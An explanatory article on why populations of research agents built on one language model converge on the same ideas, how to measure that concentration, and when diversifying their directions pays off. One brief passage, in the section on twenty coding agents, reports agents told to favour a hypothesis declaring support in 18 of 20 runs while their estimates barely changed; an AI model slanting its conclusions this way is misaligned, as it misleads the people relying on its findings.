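# Keeping automated research diverse with novelty search and quality-diversity methods

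## Why research agents built on one model choose the same directions

Automated research uses AI systems to propose research questions, run experiments and interpret the results. An organisation can run many such systems side by side, but when they all use the same underlying model, they tend to pursue the same few ideas. Some remedies come from evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by repeated variation and selection. Its methods include novelty search, which selects candidates that differ from earlier ones, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. Researchers have begun to apply such methods to research proposals that language models write.

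A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. It writes by repeatedly drawing a fragment according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. A research agent is a language model with tools, such as a place to run code, that proposes research directions and may also carry out the experiments. All the agents working on one field or problem at the same time form a population.

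Suppose 100 copies of one model, working in separate sessions and unable to see each other's work, are each told to pick a promising AI safety project. A hundred human researchers would bring different training and supervisors to the choice, but the copies have identical parameters and instructions, so they differ only in their random draws. Their common leanings about what is plausible and interesting are their shared prior. If eighty of them propose versions of one project, the likely result is crowding, which means more agents work on a direction than its value justifies. This can happen without any agent making a mistake, since the project may well be the best one for any agent working alone.

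In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on the company's Claude models the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method recovered, from 0 to 1, and two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. With no assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents "all quickly settled on similar ideas", though they still scored almost three times the human figure. When each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting point, their approaches stayed varied and the team reached 0.97. Each condition had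 only one team, and the agents shared a forum, so some of the convergence may have been copying. Running the agents in separate sessions is a cleaner way to test whether they converge because they share a model's prior.

### Where the agreement comes from

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, ran that test on fitness products. They asked 99 people and 99 independent sessions of GPT-4o for ten product ideas each, then sorted every idea by the kind of exercise or health goal, the psychological need and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

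Their explanation begins with pre-training. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher may propose a hiking app that follows migration routes. Pre-training combines everyone's knowledge into one distribution, and every copy of the model draws from all of it. The gap in variety between people and models already appeared in the first idea of each session, before anything earlier in the session could influence it. The first ideas from random groups of ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, while those from groups of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and better model, covered only 4.2, close to the 3 that ten identical ideas would have covered.

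Post-training usually narrows the output further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the probability of answers with a high predicted reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the underlying point: if only reward counts, putting all probability on the single highest-reward answer is an optimal solution. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The distribution that best balances the two is

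$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. With β at 0.1, two projects that were equally likely before training and differ by 0.5 in reward end up about 148 to 1.

The rewards themselves favour familiar answers, because annotators tend to prefer answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) discusses this tendency as typicality bias. Suppose it adds α log π₀(y) to the reward. The exponent on π₀ then rises from 1 to 1 + α/β. If α is four times β, a project that began twice as likely as its rival ends up 2⁵, or 32, times as likely, so a mild preference in the base model becomes nearly unanimous. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, however. The same paper also reports fine-tuned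 models whose outputs were more varied than the human text they were meant to match.

How much diversity a model loses in post-training, and at which stage, depends heavily on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. Two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between answers. The version trained on worked reasoning from only two teacher models lost 62% in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. The other version, trained on a broader mix of examples, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. Some of this loss is useful, because wrong answers are varied and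 post-training removes many of them. But on creative writing, the answers became more varied in vocabulary and more similar in meaning, so someone skimming 100 research proposals could mistake different wording for different ideas.

A model's repeated choices can come from quite a small amount of training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern, a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

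The last step, the agent's own choice, concentrates the copies further. Suppose the model gives a 30% probability to one project, such as detecting deception from a model's internal activity. If each of the 100 copies named the first project it produced, about 30 would name that one. But an agent told to pick something promising is more likely to list candidates and take the best. If the list comes from ten independent draws, that project is missing only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so if every copy ranks it first when it appears, about 97 of the 100 choose it. The judge, meaning whatever model, person or test scores the proposals, is here the same model that wrote them. Telling the copies to choose at random does not solve this. Work reviewed in *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models asked for a random draw collapse to one answer, even when they can describe the correct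 distribution.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-known study of this sameness is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They gave 25 models (more than 70 in the full study) 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts whose embeddings point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts.

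When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety where their training overlaps.

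Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study used too low a baseline. It compared its scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are around 0.1, and any two texts on the same topic will score higher than that. They instead measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs score above 0.8, depending on how one decides that two ideas differ. The pairs in the original study score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

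Embedding similarity also exaggerates how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's. In Deng and colleagues' example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope have a similarity score of 0.71 because the model describes both in the same phrases. Two people's nearly identical advice to eat more fruit scores only 0.37.

In the most famous example, the two reported groups of answers were an artefact, but the concentration on one idea was real. Jiang and colleagues had asked for a metaphor about time and saw two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to, the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 fresh answers. Time as a sculptor came second with 18.4%, and the weaver was fourth with 13.6%, followed by many rarer images. In the original study's answers, the river appeared in 90.2%. Nobody knows whether this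 concentration exceeds that of humans, who have long favoured the river too, because neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Counting exact matches between one-word answers is a much cruder method, but it avoids the trouble with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and allowed one word in reply. The models named oak in 95% of their answers to that request, while 31% of American students in older surveys gave it as their first answer. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

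Parikh's results also suggest some causes. The base models he tested already ranked the most popular answer first among the handful of leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. Supervised fine-tuning then produced the largest increase in how often models gave that answer. Reasoning before answering made 22 of 25 models more conventional, which fits the arithmetic of the 97 agents. But naming a tree is very different from choosing a research project, and the census doesn't estimate how much research agents would crowd into the same directions.

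### Assigning topics from the centre

An obvious way to reduce duplication is to add a coordinator, another copy of the model that lists 100 topics and gives one to each agent. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had a model suggest one direction to each of 24 researchers independently. Four received near-duplicates about uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. They then built a system that writes several candidates for each researcher and picks one, penalizing candidates that resemble those it has already picked. Across 95 researchers, the similarity between a suggestion and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, and the suggestions suited their recipients almost as well. However, the system can only pick from candidates that the model wrote.

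A list does reach further into the model's distribution than a single pick. Some of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected offered a menu of metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 images in the whole set occurred only in those menus. A coordinator's 100 topics would likewise include projects that no agent would have chosen alone. The same prior still governs which topics come up and in what order. Early items also constrain later ones: in the sessions that Deng and colleagues ran, each further idea opened about one new category out of a possible three. (People did no better.)

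Asking the coordinator for unorthodox topics only partly helps. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. A request for unusual AI safety projects would probably produce the same few projects repeatedly. In the Anthropic experiment, assigning directions did keep the agents from converging, but human researchers supplied the starting points. The experiment is good evidence for assigning topics, but it didn't test whether another copy of Claude would have written as wide a list.

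### Rewarding difference

A diversity objective is an explicit reward or rule that favours proposals unlike those already held. If thirty-nine agents have already proposed the same favourite project, the fortieth scores better by proposing something else, even something it rates as slightly less promising.

What the something else will be is far from obvious. Models that avoid the commonest answer in the census mostly land together on the next one: 91% of the condiments that were not ketchup were mustard. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded their request to demand originality. The commonest idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, while the number of distinct ideas showed no reliable increase. (Twice as many answers defied classification, so some new ideas may have escaped the count.)

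A diversity objective may add directions that the population would not otherwise have reached, or it may only spread the agents over directions the model already tends to propose. Spreading alone would help an organisation whose 97 agents are all doing one project, but it would not uncover a project that no copy proposes because of their shared prior.

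## Measuring how concentrated a population's research directions are

Before an organisation gives its research agents a diversity objective, it needs a baseline record of what they choose without one. Otherwise it can't tell whether the objective changed anything. To get the baseline, it runs the agents in separate sessions with their usual instructions and tools, and saves each proposal before any agent reads another's. Later it repeats the procedure with the diversity objective and keeps everything else the same, including the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model draws less probable fragments of text. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), in which AI agents tested hypotheses on a dataset, set the temperature to 1.0 so that random draws would add variety to the analyses.

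The organisation can then sort the proposals into labelled directions and count the agents in each, or compare the texts without labels using embeddings.

### Counting the agents in each direction

Suppose a reader sorts ten agents' proposals into four directions, with six agents in one, two in another, and one in each of the remaining two. The shares pᵢ are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective number of directions is

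$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum of squared shares is 0.42, which is the probability that two agents drawn at random with replacement chose the same direction. If k directions were equally popular, this probability would be 1/k, so these ten agents overlap as much as if they were spread evenly over 1/0.42, or about 2.4, directions. This is the effective number of directions. If 97 of 100 agents choose one project and the other three each choose a different one, the effective number is 1.06. The effective number cannot exceed the number of agents, so comparisons between populations need equal numbers of proposals.

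Shannon entropy starts from the same shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Shannon entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same direction and ln k when k directions are equally popular. For the ten agents it is 1.09, which corresponds to e^1.09, or about 3.0, directions. This is higher than the effective number of 2.4 because squaring the shares shrinks the contribution of the small directions. Both 3.0 and 2.4 are Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species and which have the general form (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). Setting q to 0 counts the directions, letting q approach 1 gives the exponential of the entropy, and setting q to 2 gives the effective number.

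The choice of q matters most when most of a population is clustered together and there are a few outliers. If ninety of a hundred agents pick one project and the other ten each pick their own, the plain count is 11, the entropy version is 1.7 and the effective number is 1.2. The effective number is more useful to an organisation worried about paying for the same work many times, while the plain count is more useful to someone hoping for a rare direction.

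All of these numbers depend on where the reader draws the boundaries between directions. If the six crowded proposals count as two directions with three agents each, the effective number rises from 2.4 to 4.2, though no proposal has changed. The labelling scheme therefore has to be the same for the baseline and the later measurement. With labels, two neighbouring topics also count as just as different as two unrelated ones.

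Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used entropy to compare models with human researchers in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a few earlier works it had probably built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model to propose a new idea. They then assigned every idea, human or model, to one of seven kinds of research opportunity, such as a contradiction or a gap in the evidence, and one of seven kinds of method.

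Chen and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, here ln 7, so that scores run from 0 to 1. For opportunities, the human papers scored 0.926 and the models scored 0.550 to 0.758, equivalent to about 6.1 equally common kinds for people and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models. The gap was smaller for methods, at 0.920 against 0.723 to 0.879. The most common opportunity in the models' ideas was connecting separate lines of work, which accounted for 47% to 64% of their ideas and 12% of the human ones. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it included an instruction to look for gaps across the papers supplied. Because those papers fixed the topic, the result describes the form of the ideas and doesn't show how many topics a population would cover if it could choose its own.

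### Comparing the texts directly

Mean pairwise cosine distance is the most common measure that needs no labels. With zᵢ as the embedding of proposal i, scaled to length 1, it is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - z_i \cdot z_j)$$

D is intuitive and takes little compute, but it barely rises as a fairly diverse population becomes more diverse. In a large population spread evenly over k unrelated directions, D is about 1 − 1/k, so going from ten directions to a hundred only raises it from 0.90 to 0.99.

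Averaging also hides duplicates. If ten agents are split evenly between two completely unrelated projects, their mean distance is 0.556. Ten agents on ten different projects, with every pair 0.556 apart, have the same mean distance, but an organisation would much rather have this second population.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, does tell them apart. One fills a table K with the similarity of every proposal to every other, where each proposal's similarity to itself is 1, and divides it by the number of proposals n. The score is

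$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which describe how much of the table each independent pattern in it accounts for. If the proposals fall into groups of identical texts with nothing in common between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares, and the score equals the entropy version of the count. The five-and-five population scores 2, while the ten distinct projects score 6.

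If the ten agents are split 6-2-1-1 and the four directions are unrelated, the Vendi score is 3.0. If one of the lone proposals has a similarity of 0.7 to the crowded direction, the score falls to about 2.6, while measures based on labels don't change. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, so the effective number also has a version that accounts for similarity.

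Friedman and Dieng found the duplicate problem in real data. One molecule generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules had little in common on average, but many were exact copies of one another.

The Vendi score can still be too low, because embeddings place different ideas on one subject close together. Ten different ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.7 would score only 3.2. A set of proposals that experts agree are all different can provide a useful score to compare the population's score with. Random noise scores high, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside the Vendi score.

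Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). They distinguish variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which only one of these properties increased at a time, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did so badly that they advise against it. Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the embeddings, did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. These results may not carry over exactly to research proposals, because the tests used single sentences and individual results changed with the embedding model.

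A simpler method is to count ideas as duplicates when their similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, and found only 200 non-duplicates among 4,000 generated ideas per topic. In the fitness-product experiment, Deng and colleagues used both a threshold and average dissimilarity. The default model's ideas were the least diverse by both measures. The best of their prompting methods, which combined different personas with step-by-step reasoning, produced a higher share of unique ideas than people did (100% against 98.8%), but its ideas were less dissimilar on average. Changing the measure may therefore reverse a small difference in diversity, but usually not a large one.

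### Research agents against published papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, applied mean pairwise distance to 219,655 ideas from research agents, covering 155 research areas in 12 fields. Each run started with the titles and abstracts of five related seed papers published between 2020 and 2025. Tang and Yang combined five agent frameworks, from a single prompt to a tournament between competing hypotheses, with five models. Four were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth was GPT-5.4, which they ran on only a small sample from 2022 because of cost. Every framework prompted its model for novel ideas, and all but the single prompt could search the literature available at the time.

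To make the texts comparable, they had one model reduce every idea and every human paper to its research question and methods before embedding it. The agents came out narrower on all three of the main measures:

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers | Human papers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (mean distance between ideas in one area) | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers |
| Distance from the centre of the five seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one seed paper |
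| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one seed paper |

The gap in breadth appeared in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, where the agents were ahead by a negligible 0.008 but still stayed closer to the seed papers and covered fewer keywords. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the five models, 0.518 against 0.585, so the narrowness isn't limited to small models. Combining models helped only a little, since ideas from different models were still 0.570 apart on average. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that 12 frontier models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences.

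Tang and Yang also used a model to label what was new in each idea. By these labels, 90.4% of the ideas contained a method absent from the seed papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. This is probably the most worrying result for someone managing a population, because the agents mostly varied how to study existing questions.

The human papers, however, were filtered in a way that the agents' ideas were not. Researchers drop a project when someone else publishes it first, and reviewers reject repetition, so near-duplicates disappear from the human set. Reviewers also reject strange ideas, which makes the set less varied. A fairer baseline would be unfiltered proposals that people wrote from the same five papers. Filtering is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people's unfiltered ideas in Deng and colleagues' experiment were also more varied than the model's.

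The comparison of distances is especially uneven because an agent had to ground its idea in all five seed papers, while a later human paper qualified by citing just one, perhaps in passing. The agents' distance also depended heavily on the framework. It was 0.265 with the single prompt and 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, in which simulated researchers discuss a plan.

Yet Agent Laboratory's ideas, which were the farthest from the seed papers, were also the closest to one another, with a breadth of 0.541. The shared prior could explain this, but so could the prompt's instruction that agents in every field specify machine learning models and datasets.

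The seed papers probably make the agents' ideas look broader than they are, because ideas within an area came from many different sets of seed papers, and some of the distance between the ideas reflects the distance between the sets. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) separates variation between sets from variation within them. For each model and topic, it takes 50 ideas generated from ten sets of papers and calculates diversity within each set as well as across all 50. The figure within a set is the better guide for an organisation that gives all its agents the same brief.

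The keyword measure has a different problem. It measures how well agents predict popular topics more than how diverse their research is. Agents score higher for covering the topics that most people work on a year later, so a population would get no credit for finding a good direction that nobody else pursued.

The breadth gap of 0.045 is hard to interpret. The agents' ideas could all be slightly closer together, or most could be as varied as human papers while some are near-copies. Tang and Yang repeated the analysis using each idea's distance from the centre of its area and again found the agents' ideas closer together, but both measures are averages, so neither can distinguish these cases. A Vendi score or a count of labelled directions could distinguish them. The direction of the result is fairly credible, because mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on variety and balance in Su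 and colleagues' tests when used with the family of embedding models that Tang and Yang's belongs to.

### Twenty agents with the same question

Agents can also choose similar methods when the question is fixed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied with identical data. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each and compared them with 20 of the human teams.

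Each team or run could try several specifications, which are complete sets of choices about the data and the statistical model. Claude Code produced an average of 53 per run and Codex 18, while the human teams produced 16. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and that Claude Code exceeded it.

For Codex, that conclusion depends on counting specifications. The study also compared pairs of specifications across 174 possible choices, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number that appear in either. The median similarity was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. Codex tried about as many specifications as the human teams did, but its specifications were much more alike.

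Claude Code's result is better evidence against crowding, though not conclusive. The comparison includes pairs from the same run, so runs that each try dozens of variations can look diverse even if they all begin with the same plan. The runs show signs of such a common plan. Claude Code's usual main specification put the number of immigrants and the rate of new arrivals into one model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as a well-known earlier study, as did a quarter of the human teams. Its largest group of identical specifications had 18 members, compared with 3 in the largest human group. Comparing only the main specification of each run would measure crowding between agents.

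The agents' conclusions need a separate count, because a population can use varied methods and still report almost unanimous conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs declaring support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20.

### A human baseline that is itself narrowing

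Comparisons with human research also depend on the year. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally attention was divided among them, using the Gini coefficient:

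$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of keywords and xᵢ is the number of papers featuring keyword i, sorted from smallest to largest. A value of 0 means that every keyword appears in the same number of papers. The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. By 2025 it had risen from 0.26 to 0.33. Over the same period, AI grew from 40% of computer-science papers to more than 55%. Across the whole dataset, 54% of researchers' recorded moves between subfields were into AI.

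A keyword only roughly represents an idea, and a burst of rare new terms would also raise the Gini coefficient without anyone abandoning a topic. In computer science, though, the growth of AI and the movement of researchers into it also suggest rising concentration. The coefficient would be a poor choice for a population of agents, because it measures only how evenly they are spread across the chosen projects, not how many projects they chose. The ten agents split 6-2-1-1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.40, but if all ten chose the same project it would be 0, the score for perfect equality.

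AI tools may be causing some of the narrowing. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied collectively by 4.6%. Matching the breadth of computer-science papers from 2025 is therefore probably easier for agents than matching that of papers from 2015. An organisation that uses human papers as a benchmark should fix the period in advance, and judge its diversity objective mainly against its own agents' baseline.

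## Deciding how much diversity is worth its cost

When a diversity objective moves an agent away from the favourite project, the agent usually ends up on one that looks less promising. Whether the move is worthwhile depends largely on whether agents working on the same project would fail for the same reasons.

### A portfolio of three directions

Suppose an organisation has three agents and three possible directions, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The directions are independent, and one success is enough. If all three agents take the first direction and succeed or fail together, the chance of a success is 0.3. If each agent takes a different direction, the organisation fails only when all three directions fail, so the chance of a success is

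$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9) = 0.496$$

Spreading out raises the organisation's chance by almost two-thirds, even though the average agent's own chance falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

Copies of one model are likely to share plans and blind spots, but some failures come from bugs or unlucky draws that the other copies avoid. If each agent on the first direction had an independent 0.3 chance of success, the probability that at least one of three succeeds would be 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, and putting all three there would be the better choice.

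Real duplicates probably fall in between. Suppose the first direction is sound with probability 0.6 and, if it is sound, each agent makes it work half the time. One agent still has a 0.3 chance of success, but three together have a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.525 chance. The best choice is then to put two agents on the first direction and one on the second.

| How agents on one direction behave | All three on the first | Two on the first, one on the second | One on each |
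|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Half of them succeed if the direction is sound | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| They succeed or fail independently | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| They can only succeed as a team of three | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Concentrating also makes more sense when the first direction is much better than the others. If its chance were 0.9 instead of 0.3, and duplicates still failed together, spreading out would only raise the total from 0.90 to 0.93. Even a small benefit from extra agents could outweigh that gain. Concentrating would win, for example, if three agents could raise the first direction's chance to 0.95.

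An organisation can find out roughly which case it is in by giving several agents the same project and comparing the results. If the agents nearly always succeed or fail together, the organisation should have them take more varied approaches.

### Dividing scientists between methods

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem among human scientists. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than guessing and building models, so they all use it, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but someone directing the whole community would have assigned a few to guessing and building models.

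Kitcher describes each method by how its chance of success grows with the number of workers n. In his simpler case the early workers help most:

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here pᵢ is the chance the method would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly additional workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N workers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

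$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Splitting the agents between the two methods raises the chance of success whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With ten agents, k = 0.3, p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2, the formula gives 5.7 agents for the first method, which rounds to six. Putting six agents on the first method and four on the second gives a 0.39 chance of success, compared with 0.29 if all ten work on the first. If p₂ were only 0.01, all ten should work on the first.

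The answer can change when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's other curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off once kN workers have joined:

$$p_i(n) = \frac{p_i\,(3n^2 - 2n^3/kN)}{k^2N^2}$$

If a method needs all ten agents to reach its full prospect, one agent achieves less than 3% of that prospect and five achieve half. Splitting the agents evenly between two such methods, with prospects of 0.3 and 0.2, would then give 0.25, so all ten should work on the better method, which would give 0.3. If each method needed only five agents, the even split would achieve the full prospects of both.

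Kitcher also found that selfish scientists may divide themselves better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A scientist then gains by leaving a crowded method when

$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

In the ten-agent example without a critical mass, this rule results in seven agents working on the first method and three on the second. Their chance of success is 0.38, almost as high as with the best possible division. A diversity objective can have much the same effect if it divides the credit for a direction among the agents that choose it.

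This incentive can fail when the second method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person switching to it can't make it worthwhile. Kitcher's solution is to have a laboratory director move a whole group at once. Similarly, if an organisation rewards its agents individually, none of them may ever start a project that needs five agents, so the organisation would have to assign a team.

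Strevens developed the argument about prizes in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and later ones get little or nothing. He argues that this allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little benefit to society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that the argument relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first reports are wrong, a second agent on the same project provides a useful check. Such checks matter for research agents because, as Alizadeh and colleagues found, their conclusions can change while their estimates stay almost the same. An organisation should therefore plan some deliberate replication separately from its diversity objective, because that objective would penalize the repeated work.

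### Keeping alternatives alive for long enough

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chances of success in advance, but scientists usually have to learn them by trying, and early results can mislead a whole community. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this with simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates its beliefs using its own results and those of its neighbours in a network. When all the scientists see each other's results, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Scientists who see only two neighbours' results settle on the better method more often.

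Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach tissue, partly because it used an unsuitable stain, and most researchers dropped the theory. The theory was right, and two of the scientists who revived it won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Stubborn beliefs also protected the better method in Zollman's simulations. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the advantage of limited communication depends heavily on the models' settings, so these models are a poor guide to how much real agents should share. The benefit of transient diversity appears in a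 wider range of models. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that produce it can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

An organisation could apply its diversity objective to only some of its agents. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, and followers, who prefer them. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and mixed populations were ideal in many research domains.

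*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) models a community of 100 scientists who can consult an AI system. Each scientist's approach is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on five others (an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5), so improving one part of an approach can spoil another. The scientists normally change one choice at random or copy a more successful neighbour. In one version, they sometimes consult an AI oracle instead of a neighbour. The oracle picks one of the ten best scientists at random and passes on four of that scientist's choices, which the recipient adopts only if they help.

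The community with the oracle improved quickly but then settled on a worse solution than the community without AI. Its members' approaches also became similar faster. A personalized AI, which tested all 16 combinations of the four choices for each scientist, avoided this when scientists consulted it rarely. When they consulted it often, they again stopped improving too early. With frequent consultation, the community did best when only half the scientists had the personalized AI, probably because the others kept exploring.

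This result doesn't transfer directly to a population of research agents. The simulated oracle spreads solutions that somebody has already found, whereas a shared prior makes agents alike before any of them has found anything. But the model shows that consulting a common source can look successful at first and still lead to a worse result. An organisation that evaluates its diversity objective after a short trial could therefore easily reject an objective that would have improved its results later.

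### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Experiments with actual research agents have given conflicting answers. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta (2025) analysed about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine learning competitions. Agents earn medals by matching the scores of the best human entrants. Each run began with up to five draft solutions. The team measured diversity as the Shannon entropy of the kinds of model the drafts planned to train, such as decision trees or neural networks for images. Agents with more diverse drafts tended to win more medals.

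That correlation is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the agents formed two clusters. Agents running on three OpenAI language models won more medals and planned an average of 3.5 kinds of model in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for agents running on three other language models. A more capable language model could easily produce both the variety and the medals.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. In the normal condition, they told agents to write varied drafts of increasing complexity. In the low-diversity condition, they dropped both instructions and told agents to produce similar ideas. This change raised the share of competitions in which agents tried no more than two kinds of model from 40% to 70%. It also lowered the medal rate by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4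 with another.

About half of this drop came from two competitions on converting text into a standard form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to train the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes made this mistake too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. This closely resembles the portfolio case in which duplicates fail together.

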